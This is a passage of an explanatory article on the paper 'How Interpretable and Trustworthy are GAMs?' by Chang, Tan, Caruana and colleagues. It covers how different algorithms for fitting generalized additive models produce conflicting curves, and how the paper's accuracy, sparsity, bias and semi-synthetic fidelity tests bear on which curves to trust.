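# "How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?": Rich Caruana and colleagues on when to believe an interpretable model

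## Generalized additive models and the question the paper asks

A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts by adding up separate contributions, one for each input variable. A GAM for a patient's risk of dying in hospital might add contributions from age, blood pressure and each illness on the patient's record. Each contribution depends on only one variable, so a person can draw it as a single curve, and the curves together show the whole model. The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed GAMs in the 1980s and fitted them with smooth curves. Machine-learning researchers have since found other ways to fit them, which do not always produce the same curves.

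In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues compared nine ways of training a GAM and asked which to believe when their curves conflict. The work came out of an internship at Microsoft Research. Its authors were Chun-Hao Chang and Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto, Sarah Tan of Cornell University, Ben Lengerich of Carnegie Mellon University and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research. A preprint appeared in June 2020, and a revised version followed in 2021 at KDD, a large data-mining conference.

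### Caruana's case for readable models

Caruana is a machine-learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon and taught at Cornell before he joined Microsoft, according to a speaker biography from BigInsight, a Norwegian research centre. Much of his work concerns medicine, and so does his argument for readable models. A learning algorithm picks up whatever patterns in the data help it predict. Most are useful, but a few, as he explained in a Microsoft Research (2018) podcast, are real but wrong for the model's intended use. Testing will not catch these, because the test records come from the same source as the training records, so a model that has learned such a pattern scores better.

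He learned this from a project in the mid-1990s on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital, which he recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). A rule-based model produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because asthmatics reached care sooner and doctors treated them aggressively, but using it to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The team decided not to use its more accurate neural network on patients because nobody could see what else it had learned. A GAM fitted to the same data years later also showed lower risk for patients with heart disease and chest pain.

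The asthma curve described the data accurately but would have been a bad guide to treatment. Caruana says explicitly that GAMs are not causal models, and adds that an insurer, who only needs to forecast deaths, could use the asthma effect as it stands. So for this paper's purposes, a trustworthy curve is one that faithfully shows the pattern in the data. A doctor or other expert can then look at the pattern and decide whether anyone should act on it.

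His practical advice follows from that division of labour. Caruana recommends keeping sensitive variables such as race, which modellers often delete before training. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he writes "Let model become as biased as it can be", and tells the user to edit or delete the biased curve afterwards. He also holds that making a model readable now reduces accuracy little or not at all on tabular data, which means data in rows and columns, such as hospital or bank records, rather than images or speech. But his advice about race works only if the bias actually appears in the curve for race.

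### How a GAM makes a prediction

In the notation that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, use for the software package of that name, a GAM has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $E[y]$ is its expected value, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of "yes". The total starts from the constant $\beta_0$, which is the same for everyone. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that gives the amount each value of variable $x_j$ adds to or subtracts from the total. The symbol $\sum_j$ means that the model adds up these amounts over all its variables, with one curve for each.

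The remaining piece, $g$, is the link function. A sum of curves can come out at any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and the link function connects the two scales. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is the log-odds,

$$g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, negative values mean less and positive values more. To get from a total $s$ back to a probability, one computes $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

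If a model has a constant of −2 and a patient's age adds 0.8 and blood pressure adds 0.3, the total is −2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.9. Since $1/(1+e^{0.9})$ is about 0.29, the predicted risk is 29%. It would have been 12% with the constant alone and 23% with the constant and age. Anyone with the graphs and a calculator can repeat this for any patient. Equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability. The 0.3 for blood pressure raises this patient's risk by about six percentage points, but would raise it by about three and a half if added to the constant alone.

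The formula does not fix the height of each curve. Raising the whole age curve by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. By convention, software shifts each curve so that its average contribution over the data is zero. No such convention can resolve the larger ambiguity described later.

### What each training algorithm favours

Every algorithm used to fit the curves has an inductive bias, which is a tendency, present before training, towards certain kinds of pattern. Two such tendencies matter in this comparison. One is towards a particular shape of curve (smooth, stepped, flat or straight), and the other is towards a particular way of dividing an effect among variables that carry overlapping information.

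Several of the methods use boosted trees. A decision tree splits the data at some value, say a blood pressure of 175, and assigns one number to the patients below it and another to those above. Boosting adds many such trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the residual, the error left by the trees before it. If every tree uses only one variable, the trees for age add up to a curve for age, and the result is a GAM. The curve is made up of many small steps, and it can jump wherever the data do.

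Caruana's group at Microsoft developed the version called the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM. It grows a small tree on the first variable, updates the residual, does the same for each of the other variables, and then starts again. The model adds only a small fraction of each tree's correction. Chang and colleagues set this fraction, the learning rate, to 0.01 and allowed up to 20,000 rounds. They also used bagging, training on many random resamples of the data and averaging the results. Because each round includes every variable, not just the most useful one, the EBM tends to spread an effect over all the variables that carry it. EBMs can also include terms for pairs of variables, but the paper compares curves for single variables.

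For contrast, Chang and colleagues built EBM-BF ("best first"). It works like EBM, except that it grows each tree on whichever variable reduces the error most instead of taking the variables in turn. Strong variables therefore get most of the trees, and a weak variable may end up with a flat line even if it has some effect.

XGB is a GAM made with XGBoost, a popular boosting package. Chang and colleagues limited each tree to one split, so that no tree could combine two variables, and averaged 100 bagged runs. XGBoost also picks the best variable at each step, but its fitting procedure differs from the EBM's in other ways, such as using second derivatives of the error and its own regularization. In XGB-L2, the variant they made to imitate the EBM, each tree uses a single variable drawn at random, which again lets weak variables contribute.

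Spline represents the older tradition. A spline is a chain of polynomial pieces that meet smoothly, and the fitting procedure penalises curves that bend too much. This favours gradual change, so a sudden drop at one value comes out as a broad dip or disappears. Beyond the bulk of the data, the curve tends to continue in the direction it was already going. Chang and colleagues used cubic splines from the Python package pygam, with 50 basis functions, the building blocks of each curve. They also tried mgcv, the standard package in R, but found it unstable on two of their ten datasets, so their results for Spline, strictly speaking, apply only to pygam.

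FLAM, the fused lasso additive model, gives every distinct value of a variable its own weight and then charges for differences between neighbouring weights. If the weights for one variable, in order, are $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots, \theta_n$, the charge is proportional to

$$|\theta_2-\theta_1| + |\theta_3-\theta_2| + \dots + |\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}|.$$

A penalty on absolute differences shrinks small differences to exactly zero. The resulting curve is flat except for a few steps, and often it has no steps at all.

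The baseline is logistic regression, a GAM in which every shape function is a straight line, $f_j(x_j) = w_j x_j$, so it cannot represent a risk that falls and then rises. Chang and colleagues added two cruder variants as further baselines, which brings the count to nine.

The EBM has changed since the paper, which affects anyone repeating these comparisons with current software. One of its developers explains on GitHub that the default is no longer purely cyclic and calls the new scheme "semi-greedy". The current InterpretML documentation gives a default of ten greedy steps, which pick the best variable, for every cyclic step. An EBM trained today with default settings is therefore somewhere between the paper's EBM and its EBM-BF. Users who want the original behaviour have to set the ratio of greedy to cyclic steps to zero.

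### Why equal accuracy does not fix the curves

Suppose two columns of a dataset are identical, perhaps because a hospital stores the same measurement twice, and the true effect of the measurement is $2x$. One model can assign $2x$ to the first column and nothing to the second, while another can assign $x$ to each. The effects add up to the same total for every patient, so the two models make the same predictions and are equally accurate by any measure based on them. More data won't distinguish the models, because the two values will be identical for every new patient too.

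The two models still produce different graphs. The second column looks irrelevant in the first model and as important as the first column in the other. Other splits can be more misleading. In a 2017 keynote, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana used the same arithmetic with an effect of $10x$, which a model can split as 10 and 0, as 5 and 5, or as 100 and −90. Read on its own, the −90 curve would make the second variable look strongly protective. The split also affects predictions if the hospital stops filling in the second column and leaves zeros there. The model that assigns all of $2x$ to the first column is unaffected, while the even split loses half the effect.

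These models fit the data equally well, so the algorithm determines which one we get. We can work out the EBM's result by hand in an idealised case where each tree fits the whole remaining effect and the algorithm keeps one hundredth of it. The first column gets $0.02x$, which leaves $1.98x$. The second gets $0.0198x$, and they go on alternating. In the limit the first column has about $1.005x$ and the second about $0.995x$, almost an even split. With a learning rate of 1, the first column would have got all $2x$ on its first turn. The even split therefore depends on small steps as much as on taking turns, which is why Nori and colleagues insist on a very low learning rate, "so that feature order does not matter".

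An algorithm that picks the best variable at each step has no basis for choosing between exact copies. If the second column is a slightly noisy copy, however, the algorithm consistently picks the clean column, which reduces the error more, and gives it nearly all of the effect. Penalties also influence how a model divides an effect between copies. A penalty on squared weights, such as the one in the paper's logistic regression, is $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$ for the lopsided model and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ for the even one, so it favours sharing. A penalty on absolute weights is 2 for both, but if one column is a little worse, it tends to drop that column. Statisticians call these the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ penalties, and the preprint describes whole algorithms as "$\ell_2$-ish" if they spread an effect or "$\ell_1$-ish" if they concentrate it.

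Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates are common in medical and financial records, and sometimes several variables together can stand in for another one (the general condition is called concurvity). The predictions of two models then differ by too little for a test set to show which is better. Models can also differ where data are sparse. If 20 patients in a test set of 10,000 are over 100 years old, two models can have opposite curves for centenarians while their predictions differ for only 0.2% of the test set.

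This creates a problem for Caruana's advice about sensitive variables. Chang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that shows no effect for race or gender, and so looks unbiased, although the bias has moved into other variables that correlate with them. An auditor who kept race in the data, trained a GAM and inspected the curve would find a flat line and might well approve the model. A different algorithm, equally accurate on the same records, could have shown the effect. The model's readability doesn't prevent this mistake, because the auditor read the curve correctly.

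The paper's question is which GAM to believe when several are about equally accurate but their curves disagree. Caruana was not neutral, since he had helped create the EBM, one of the GAMs compared. The abstract of the June 2020 preprint recommended tree-based GAMs "for the kinds of problems and dataset sizes we worked with", which were ten yes-or-no prediction problems, mostly medical, with 457 to 284,807 records and 6 to 57 variables. The abstract of the 2021 version drops that limit and says that tree-based GAMs appear to be "the most trustworthy".

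## Equal accuracy and different curves on real data

Conflicting curves are only a puzzle if the models behind them predict about equally well. Chang and colleagues checked whether they do on their ten datasets. They split each dataset at random into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing, and ran every model five times. They scored the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than for a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

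The comparison also included two "full-complexity" models, which can combine variables freely and can't be read from graphs. One was a random forest, which averages many large trees grown on random resamples of the data. The other was XGBoost with trees up to three splits deep.

| Dataset (outcome) | Records | EBM | EBM-BF | XGB | Spline | FLAM | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost, depth 3 |
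|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 32,561 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Breast (cancer type) | 569 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Churn (lost customer) | 7,043 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,172 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 74.5 |
| Credit (fraud) | 284,807 | 98.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 |
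| Heart (disease) | 457 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| MIMIC-II (death) | 24,508 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| MIMIC-III (death) | 27,348 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 78.5 | 80.7 | 82.0 |
| Pneumonia (death) | 14,199 | 85.3 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Support2 (death) | 9,105 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
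| **Average** | | 86.6 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.6 |

The average scores of the four main GAMs (EBM, XGB, Spline and FLAM) are within 0.2 points of each other. The standard deviation between runs is much larger, at about 1.5 points on COMPAS and nearly 7 on Heart. Each Heart test set has only about 70 patients, so plain logistic regression's top score there means little. The gaps between the GAMs are larger on a few datasets. Spline is a full point behind EBM on Adult, and FLAM is about a point behind on Credit. "Equally accurate" therefore describes the four models well on COMPAS, but less well elsewhere.

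MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records, is the clear exception to GAMs matching the accuracy of black-box models. The random forest scored 86.0 there and EBM 83.4, and depth-3 XGBoost also beat every GAM. The forest's shortfall from a perfect score is about 16% smaller than EBM's (14.0 points against 16.6). This is probably because some risks in intensive care depend on combinations of variables, which a sum of single-variable curves cannot represent. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of GAMs, which lose accuracy on data dominated by high-order interactions, meaning effects that depend on several variables jointly.

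### The trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility

Caruana has used these results to make a much broader claim. In his 2022 talk in Banff, Canada, he showed a slide on the supposed trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility with the words "No Longer True for Tabular Data", and cited the KDD paper in support. He also cited a 2020 study of reoffending by Cynthia Rudin's group, in which the best interpretable models did about as well as the best black boxes. He is more careful in his practical advice at the end of the slides, where he tells users to compare an EBM's accuracy with that of neural networks, boosted trees and random forests. This comparison would be unnecessary if the trade-off no longer existed.

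The paper supports the narrower claim that GAMs matched two particular black boxes on average over ten datasets. Other groups have since tested more datasets and stronger competing models. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) changer or not?*, compared five kinds of GAM with six standard models on twelve datasets, mostly with default settings, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their classification results fit that conclusion well. The largest gap between the best black box and the best interpretable model was 0.012 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Their regression results (predicting a number instead of a yes or no) fit it less well. They describe the largest gap, 0.019 in root mean square error on a bicycle dataset, as small, but EBM's error of 0.060 was almost 50% larger than XGBoost's 0.041.

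On a harder benchmark, however, EBM falls behind boosted trees. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, went through 1,053 datasets by hand, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks, and tuned all but two of their 16 models extensively. They report Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, in which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one in a head-to-head comparison. With tuning and ensembling, EBM reached 1,292, ahead of random forest at 1,201 and linear models at 919, while LightGBM, a boosted-tree package, reached 1,532. By the Elo formula, this 240-point lead means LightGBM should beat EBM on about 80% of datasets.

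The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can predict on a new one with little or no further training. An October 2026 leaderboard printed in *TabAbax* (2026) gives EBM an Elo score of 1,302 on the classification datasets, between tuned random forest (1,185) and LightGBM (1,416). The best foundation model scores 1,929. Elo ignores the size of wins, but the leaderboard also reports each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset, which was 22% for EBM, 19% for LightGBM and 4% for the best foundation model. By this measure, boosted trees like LightGBM are only a little ahead of EBM, and the best foundation model is far ahead of both.

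On some problems, the models are still about equally accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models for heart-disease screening on health-survey data. EBM scored an AUC of 84.30, XGBoost 84.30, CatBoost (another boosted-tree package) 84.39 and the foundation model TabICL 84.40. EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. On data like these, choosing the readable model loses almost no accuracy. It is hard to know whether a new dataset is of this kind without trying both, and the slogan from Banff is too strong as a general claim about tabular data.

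Accuracy is even less help in choosing among interpretable models when the problem is binary classification. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 binary classification datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best in regression. In classification, the ranking was not stable, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which method would perform best. All ten datasets in the table above are classification problems, so accuracy will often not help a user choose among GAMs.

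### What the models draw for COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset has 6,172 defendants and six variables, and the task is to predict who reoffended. EBM, EBM-BF, XGB, Spline and FLAM all score between 74.2 and 74.5.

Their curves for race nevertheless differ sharply. In the KDD version of the paper, EBM-BF shows almost no effect of race, while Spline shows a strong one, so an auditor's conclusion about whether race matters to the prediction would depend on which model they had. Five other fits in the preprint (EBM, XGB, Spline, FLAM and logistic regression) were more consistent. For each racial group, the effect had the same sign in all five, but its size varied, most of all for Asian defendants, for whom FLAM and XGB showed small effects and the other three showed large ones.

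Even within one algorithm, the size of that effect can depend on how race is coded. A program can store race as numbered categories in one column or as a separate yes-or-no column for each group. Chang and colleagues found that XGB gave Asian defendants a much smaller effect with numbered categories, although its AUC was 74.39 one way and 74.38 the other. The effect probably shrinks because a tree with a single split can only divide a numbered list into a lower and an upper part, so it takes several trees to single out a group in the middle. EBM's curves were similar under both codings.

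For the numerical variables, the models agree where there are many defendants and disagree where there are few. In the preprint, all five models show risk falling with age from 20 to 70, except that FLAM goes flat at 55. Beyond 70, EBM and XGB rise between 75 and 80 and then level off, Spline rises slowly, and logistic regression keeps falling because it can only fit a straight line. The most extreme disagreement is over length of stay in jail. FLAM is nearly flat. EBM and XGB dip at around 150 and 270 days, jump between 300 and 350, and stay level after that. Spline is lower between 100 and 300 days and then climbs steeply to about 10 at the far right of the graph. On the log-odds scale, adding 10 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which would take a defendant from a 50% risk to 99.995%. That number is not believable, but it barely lowers Spline's AUC because so few defendants stayed in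 jail that long.

### Do sparse models hide bias?

EBM-BF's flat curve for race is the paper's main example of its concern about sparse models, which base their predictions on few variables. EBM-BF is especially sparse by the paper's measure of feature density. A sparse algorithm is the most likely to produce a flat curve that misleads an auditor, because it can leave race out and let stronger variables correlated with race absorb the effect. A model that spreads its effects over all the variables would at least show the pattern, and a person could then decide whether to believe it. Chang and colleagues conclude that such models are better for finding bias.

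They support this by comparing the loss (a measure of prediction error) of EBM-BF and EBM within subgroups. On COMPAS, EBM-BF's loss was 0.49% higher than EBM's overall and 6.48% higher for Asian defendants, but 2.26% lower for Native Americans. On Adult, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, EBM-BF's loss was 5.27% higher overall and 19.05% higher for people whose race the census recorded as "Other".

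There is good reason to expect something like this from how EBM-BF chooses trees. It always grows the next tree where that lowers the error most, and with squared error, correcting an average mistake of $r$ in a group of $n$ people lowers the total error by $nr^2$. Correcting predictions that are off by 0.2 for a group of 31 lowers it by $31 \times 0.04 \approx 1.2$. Correcting a mistake of only 0.02 for all 6,172 defendants lowers it by $6{,}172 \times 0.0004 \approx 2.5$, so EBM-BF chooses that split first, although the small group's average mistake is ten times larger. Training may stop before the small group's predictions are corrected. EBM grows a tree on race in every round, even when a tree on another feature would lower the error more.

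However, the COMPAS numbers are too weak to confirm the effect. The data include only 31 Asian defendants and 11 Native Americans, so a 15% test set contains about five and two of them per run. Assuming a reoffending rate near the overall 45.5%, the observed rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points for 31 people and about fifteen for 11. A difference of 6.48% in one tiny group, with a difference in the other direction in an even smaller one, could easily be chance. Because EBM visits race in every round, it also has more opportunity to fit chance patterns in these 31 records.

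The "Other" group in Adult is larger, at 271 people, but EBM-BF is also worse on the rest of the data. The group makes up 0.8% of the data, so even a 19% higher loss contributes only about 0.16 points to the 5.27-point overall increase, if its average loss is similar to other people's. The remaining 99% of people would still have a loss just over 5% higher. The two models are therefore not equally good overall, and a user could reject EBM-BF on its overall loss without looking at race. The AUCs (92.8 and 93.0) don't show this gap because AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while a loss can also penalise probabilities that are too high or too low. The increase for "Other" is still more than three times the overall one, as expected from the mechanism, and I would count it as the better of the two pieces of evidence.

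A higher loss for a group suggests that the effect of race was lost in EBM-BF rather than shifting to correlated variables. If those variables had fully absorbed the effect, EBM-BF would predict about as well as EBM for each group, and its loss would not rise. Losing the effect may be unfair to the group, but it is not bias concealed in other variables. Comparing the two models' average predictions for each race would test for concealment directly. If the averages match even though one model's race curve is flat, other variables have absorbed the effect.

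Chang and colleagues also included runs with race or sex removed from the data. A model that never sees race can only pick up its effect through correlated variables. If the model's loss for a group stays the same, either those variables stand in for race or race had little effect to begin with. If the loss rises, they are poor substitutes. In both cases an auditor has no race curve to inspect, so deleting the variable can hide bias much as a flat curve can. The warning that sparsity can hide bias is sound, since it follows mathematically from the correlation between variables, but the subgroup losses do not establish how often this happens.

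### Oxygen, blood pressure and AIDS in intensive care

The MIMIC-II curves raise a different problem, because the more detailed models show patterns that look like mistakes. One of the 17 variables is the PFratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs move oxygen into the blood. In the curves of EBM and XGB, the risk of death drops sharply at a value of 332 and returns to its former level right after it, although there is no physiological reason for the risk to change at that value.

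Chang and colleagues trace the drop to missing data. Doctors often skip the measurement for patients whose breathing seems healthy, and whoever prepared the dataset filled the gaps with the mean, 332, so many healthier patients have exactly that value. EBM-BF's curve for this variable resembles EBM's, and FLAM's also shows the drop, but Spline's does not. A smooth curve cannot fall and recover at a single point, so these patients distort it over the whole range from 300 to 600, and a reader would see no sign of a problem with the data.

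This explanation is easier to check than most, since anyone with the dataset can count the records at 332, and later researchers have re-examined the dip. Like the asthma curve, EBM's PFratio curve is faithful to the data but unsafe to use. A patient with a measured ratio of 332 would get the low risk of patients whose ratio nobody thought it necessary to measure. Caruana now advises users not to fill in missing values before training an EBM, and to give them a separate code so that "not measured" has its own place on the graph.

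The curve for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, has three such dips, near 175, 200 and 225. EBM and XGB both show them. Spline smooths them away, and FLAM, whose penalty discourages small steps, appears to miss them as well. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors using these values as thresholds and treating patients just above them more aggressively, which lowers their risk. The Banff slides give the rule of thumb that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human decisions or policies.

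This explanation is plausible, and it would be valuable if true, because it would mean that hospital practice can be seen in a graph built from outcomes. But the blood-pressure curve contains no information about who received which treatment. To confirm the explanation, someone would have to check in treatment records whether care changes at 175. The agreement between EBM and XGB is weaker support than it seems, because both build their curves from trees, which easily produce jumps. In one of the paper's simulations, tree-based models produced abrupt jumps in the PFratio curve even though the true curve was smooth.

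AIDS is the hardest of these variables to interpret. In EBM's graph, having AIDS lowers the risk of dying in intensive care, while EBM-BF and FLAM show no effect. Chang and colleagues suggest that EBM-BF overlooks AIDS because it is a weak variable, which would make EBM's graph more accurate. The lower risk could be a real pattern in the records, like the one for asthma in the pneumonia data. It could also be a chance result from a small group, or part of another variable's effect that EBM has attributed to AIDS, and then the flat line would be closer to the truth. The AUCs are too similar to show which explanation is right (83.4 for EBM and FLAM, 83.3 for EBM-BF). A plausible story about the curve doesn't help either, because people think of it after seeing the curve and would have thought of a different story for a different curve. The real datasets show that the models disagree, sometimes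 about whether an effect exists at all, but finding out which model is right requires outside evidence about the patients or data whose true curves are known.

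## Measured fidelity and the case for tree-based models

Chang and colleagues used measurements because more graphs would not have shown which curves to believe. They first measured sparsity, which had resulted in EBM-BF's nearly flat curve for race.

### How many variables a model uses

Their measure, feature density, describes how widely a model spreads its predictions over the variables. To compute it, they remove all the curves from a trained GAM, then restore them one at a time, starting with the most important, and record the test error after each step. They scale the error to 100 with no curves and 0 with all of them, then take the area under the error line. If a model relies on a few variables, most of its error disappears in the first steps, so the area is small.

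Suppose a model has three variables and its error falls from 100 to 20, then 5, then 0. The trapezoid rule averages the error across each step, giving 60, 12.5 and 2.5. The model's density is the mean of these, 25. If each variable removed a third of the original error, the steps would average 83.3, 50 and 16.7, and the density would be 50.

Over the ten real datasets, EBM averages 20.4, Spline 19.3, XGB 18.8, FLAM 17.2 and EBM-BF 16.2. EBM is denser than EBM-BF on all ten. Because the two differ only in how they choose the next variable, this is good evidence that cycling through the variables spreads the effects. XGB-L2, which picks its variables at random, has the highest average at 21.7. Spline follows no pattern, as it is the densest model on the breast cancer data and the sparsest on Adult.

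Chang and colleagues write that the tree-based models are denser than Spline, but in their table XGB has a lower average density than Spline. The averages are a little misleading, because XGB is denser on six of the ten datasets. Its average is lower only because of the breast cancer data, where Spline has 23.4 and XGB 7.0. Without that dataset, XGB would average 20.1 and Spline 18.9.

A dense model is not always faithful. If only two of thirty variables affect an outcome, the right model is sparse. The argument for dense models is that they are useful for auditing.

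### Bias in the predictions

To get at fidelity on real data, Chang and colleagues measured bias in the statistical sense, which has nothing to do with prejudice. Imagine training the same algorithm on many samples from one population. For a patient with true risk $p$ and outcome $y$ (1 for death, 0 for survival), let $f$ be the prediction of one trained model and $\bar f$ the average prediction over all the samples. The expected squared error is then

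$$E[(y-f)^2] = \underbrace{E[(y-p)^2]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(\bar f-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{E[(f-\bar f)^2]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

No model can remove the noise, since a patient with a 30% risk either dies or doesn't. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over the samples, and variance is how much the predictions scatter from one sample to the next. If the true risk is 0.30 and the predictions average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise is 0.21, while squared bias and variance are 0.0025 each. Noise this large is one reason accuracy distinguishes the models so poorly.

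The argument for looking at bias comes from the statistician Galit Shmueli. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguishes modelling to explain, where the aim is to represent the underlying process with as little bias as possible, from modelling to predict, where the aim is to minimise bias and variance together. A model that is wrong about the process can predict better than the correct one. In linear regression, leaving out a variable with a real effect $\beta$ improves prediction whenever

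$$\sigma^2 > \beta^2 S,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $S$ is the sum of squares of whatever part of the omitted variable the others cannot predict. Take an effect of 0.1, a noise variance of 1, and two variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each record adds about 0.19 to $S$, so with fewer than about 526 records the model that ignores the real effect is expected to predict better. With uncorrelated variables the threshold would be only 100 records. Correlation makes it cheap to drop a true effect, and this is what a sparse GAM may be doing.

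Shmueli means causal explanation, while Caruana wants curves that describe the data faithfully, but the warning about prediction still applies. Chang and colleagues draw a less secure inference from it, that when two models are about equally accurate, the one with lower bias deserves more trust. An algorithm with no bias and a variance of 0.005 would have the same expected error as the one in the example above, and any single model it produced would be just as far from the truth on average. A better reason to prefer low bias is that variance is easier to notice. Retraining on resampled records reveals variance because the curves change, but a biased curve can come out the same every time.

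The procedure comes from Munson and Caruana's *On Feature Selection, Bias-Variance, and Bagging* (2009). For the GAMs, Chang and colleagues set aside 15% of the records as a test set, drew a random half of the rest five times, trained every model on each half, and averaged the five predictions for each test record. They repeated this for eight rounds. The scatter of the five predictions around their average estimates the variance. The distance from that average to the recorded outcome estimates noise and bias together, because nobody knows a real patient's true risk. Since the noise is the same for every algorithm, it doesn't affect their ranking.

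Munson and Caruana drew twenty half-samples, while the GAM study drew five. Averaging five predictions leaves about a fifth of the variance, which inflates the apparent bias of the more variable algorithms. Even so, XGB and FLAM have the least bias, though they rank worse on variance than EBM and Spline. XGB's average bias rank among the nine GAMs is 2.3, followed by FLAM at 3.1, XGB-L2 at 3.9, Spline at 4.0 and EBM at 4.1. EBM-BF averages 5.7. XGB never ranks worse than fourth on any dataset, while EBM ranges from first on Adult to sixth on COMPAS.

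This is a good result for XGB, but it doesn't favour trees in general, since Spline ranks slightly ahead of EBM. It is also a result about predictions, which can be unbiased even when the curves are misleading. In Caruana's keynote example, one of two identical columns gets $100x$ and the other $-90x$, and this split adds no bias to the predictions. Checking the curves requires data for which someone knows the right answer.

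### Tests with known curves

Chang and colleagues made semi-synthetic data from six of their datasets. They trained a GAM on the real records, kept the input variables unchanged, and replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated from the GAM's predictions. The curves of this generator are therefore the true curves for the new data, and the input variables keep their real correlations. Using EBM, XGB, FLAM, Spline and logistic regression as generators, they produced 30 datasets and trained the competing models on each.

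To score a model, Caruana and colleagues took the absolute difference between each learned curve and the true one, averaged it over the records, and summed these averages over the variables. They then rescaled the totals on each dataset so that the best model got 100 and the worst got 0.

An algorithm does best when the generator is of its own kind. Spline reproduced a Spline generator almost perfectly and did poorly on a FLAM generator, and FLAM did the reverse. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), a simulation study outside the GAM literature, found something similar. XGBoost recovered true curves with jumps and sharp turns better than a neural network did, even with 500,000 records, although the network improved with more data. The recovered curves came from partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction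 changes with one variable.

Because nobody knows in advance which kind of curve the world has produced, Chang and colleagues compared the models by their worst score over the five generators:

| Dataset | EBM | XGB | FLAM | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.0 | 30.3 | 22.9 | 13.3 |
| Churn | 13.5 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 0.0 |
| Heart | 68.7 | 68.2 | 86.9 | 69.7 |
| MIMIC-II | 61.2 | 73.9 | 62.9 | 72.7 |
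| MIMIC-III | 45.3 | 70.1 | 65.2 | 51.2 |
| Pneumonia | 40.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 3.6 |
| **Average** | 38.1 | 52.2 | 53.8 | 35.1 |

FLAM and XGB are well ahead, as they were on bias. This agreement between two quite different tests is probably the strongest evidence in the paper. EBM's lead over Spline is much weaker. Spline scores higher on four of the six datasets, and EBM's better average depends on Churn and especially Pneumonia.

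The worst-case rule also doesn't fully remove the advantage a model has on data from a similar generator. FLAM's curves are stepped, like those of trees, so three of the five generators produce stepped curves and only two produce smooth ones. Spline is therefore tested on more generators unlike itself than XGB is. Rescaling also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. If three models have errors of 1, 2 and 10, the middle one scores 89, but without the third model it would score 0.

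The simulations directly support the worry that sparse models lose true effects. Chang and colleagues score understated and exaggerated effects separately. EBM-BF had the worst score for understating effects on five of the six datasets, and its average on that measure was 4.0, against 41.1 for EBM. The subgroup losses on real data were only weak evidence that EBM-BF was losing true effects, but in the simulations the researchers knew the effects were present. Spline tended to exaggerate effects, probably because its curves overshoot where there are few records.

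### False jumps in blood pressure

In the simulation with Spline as the generator, the true curve for systolic blood pressure was smooth, but the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Chang and colleagues had attributed dips in the real data at these two values, and at a third, to doctors treating patients more aggressively.

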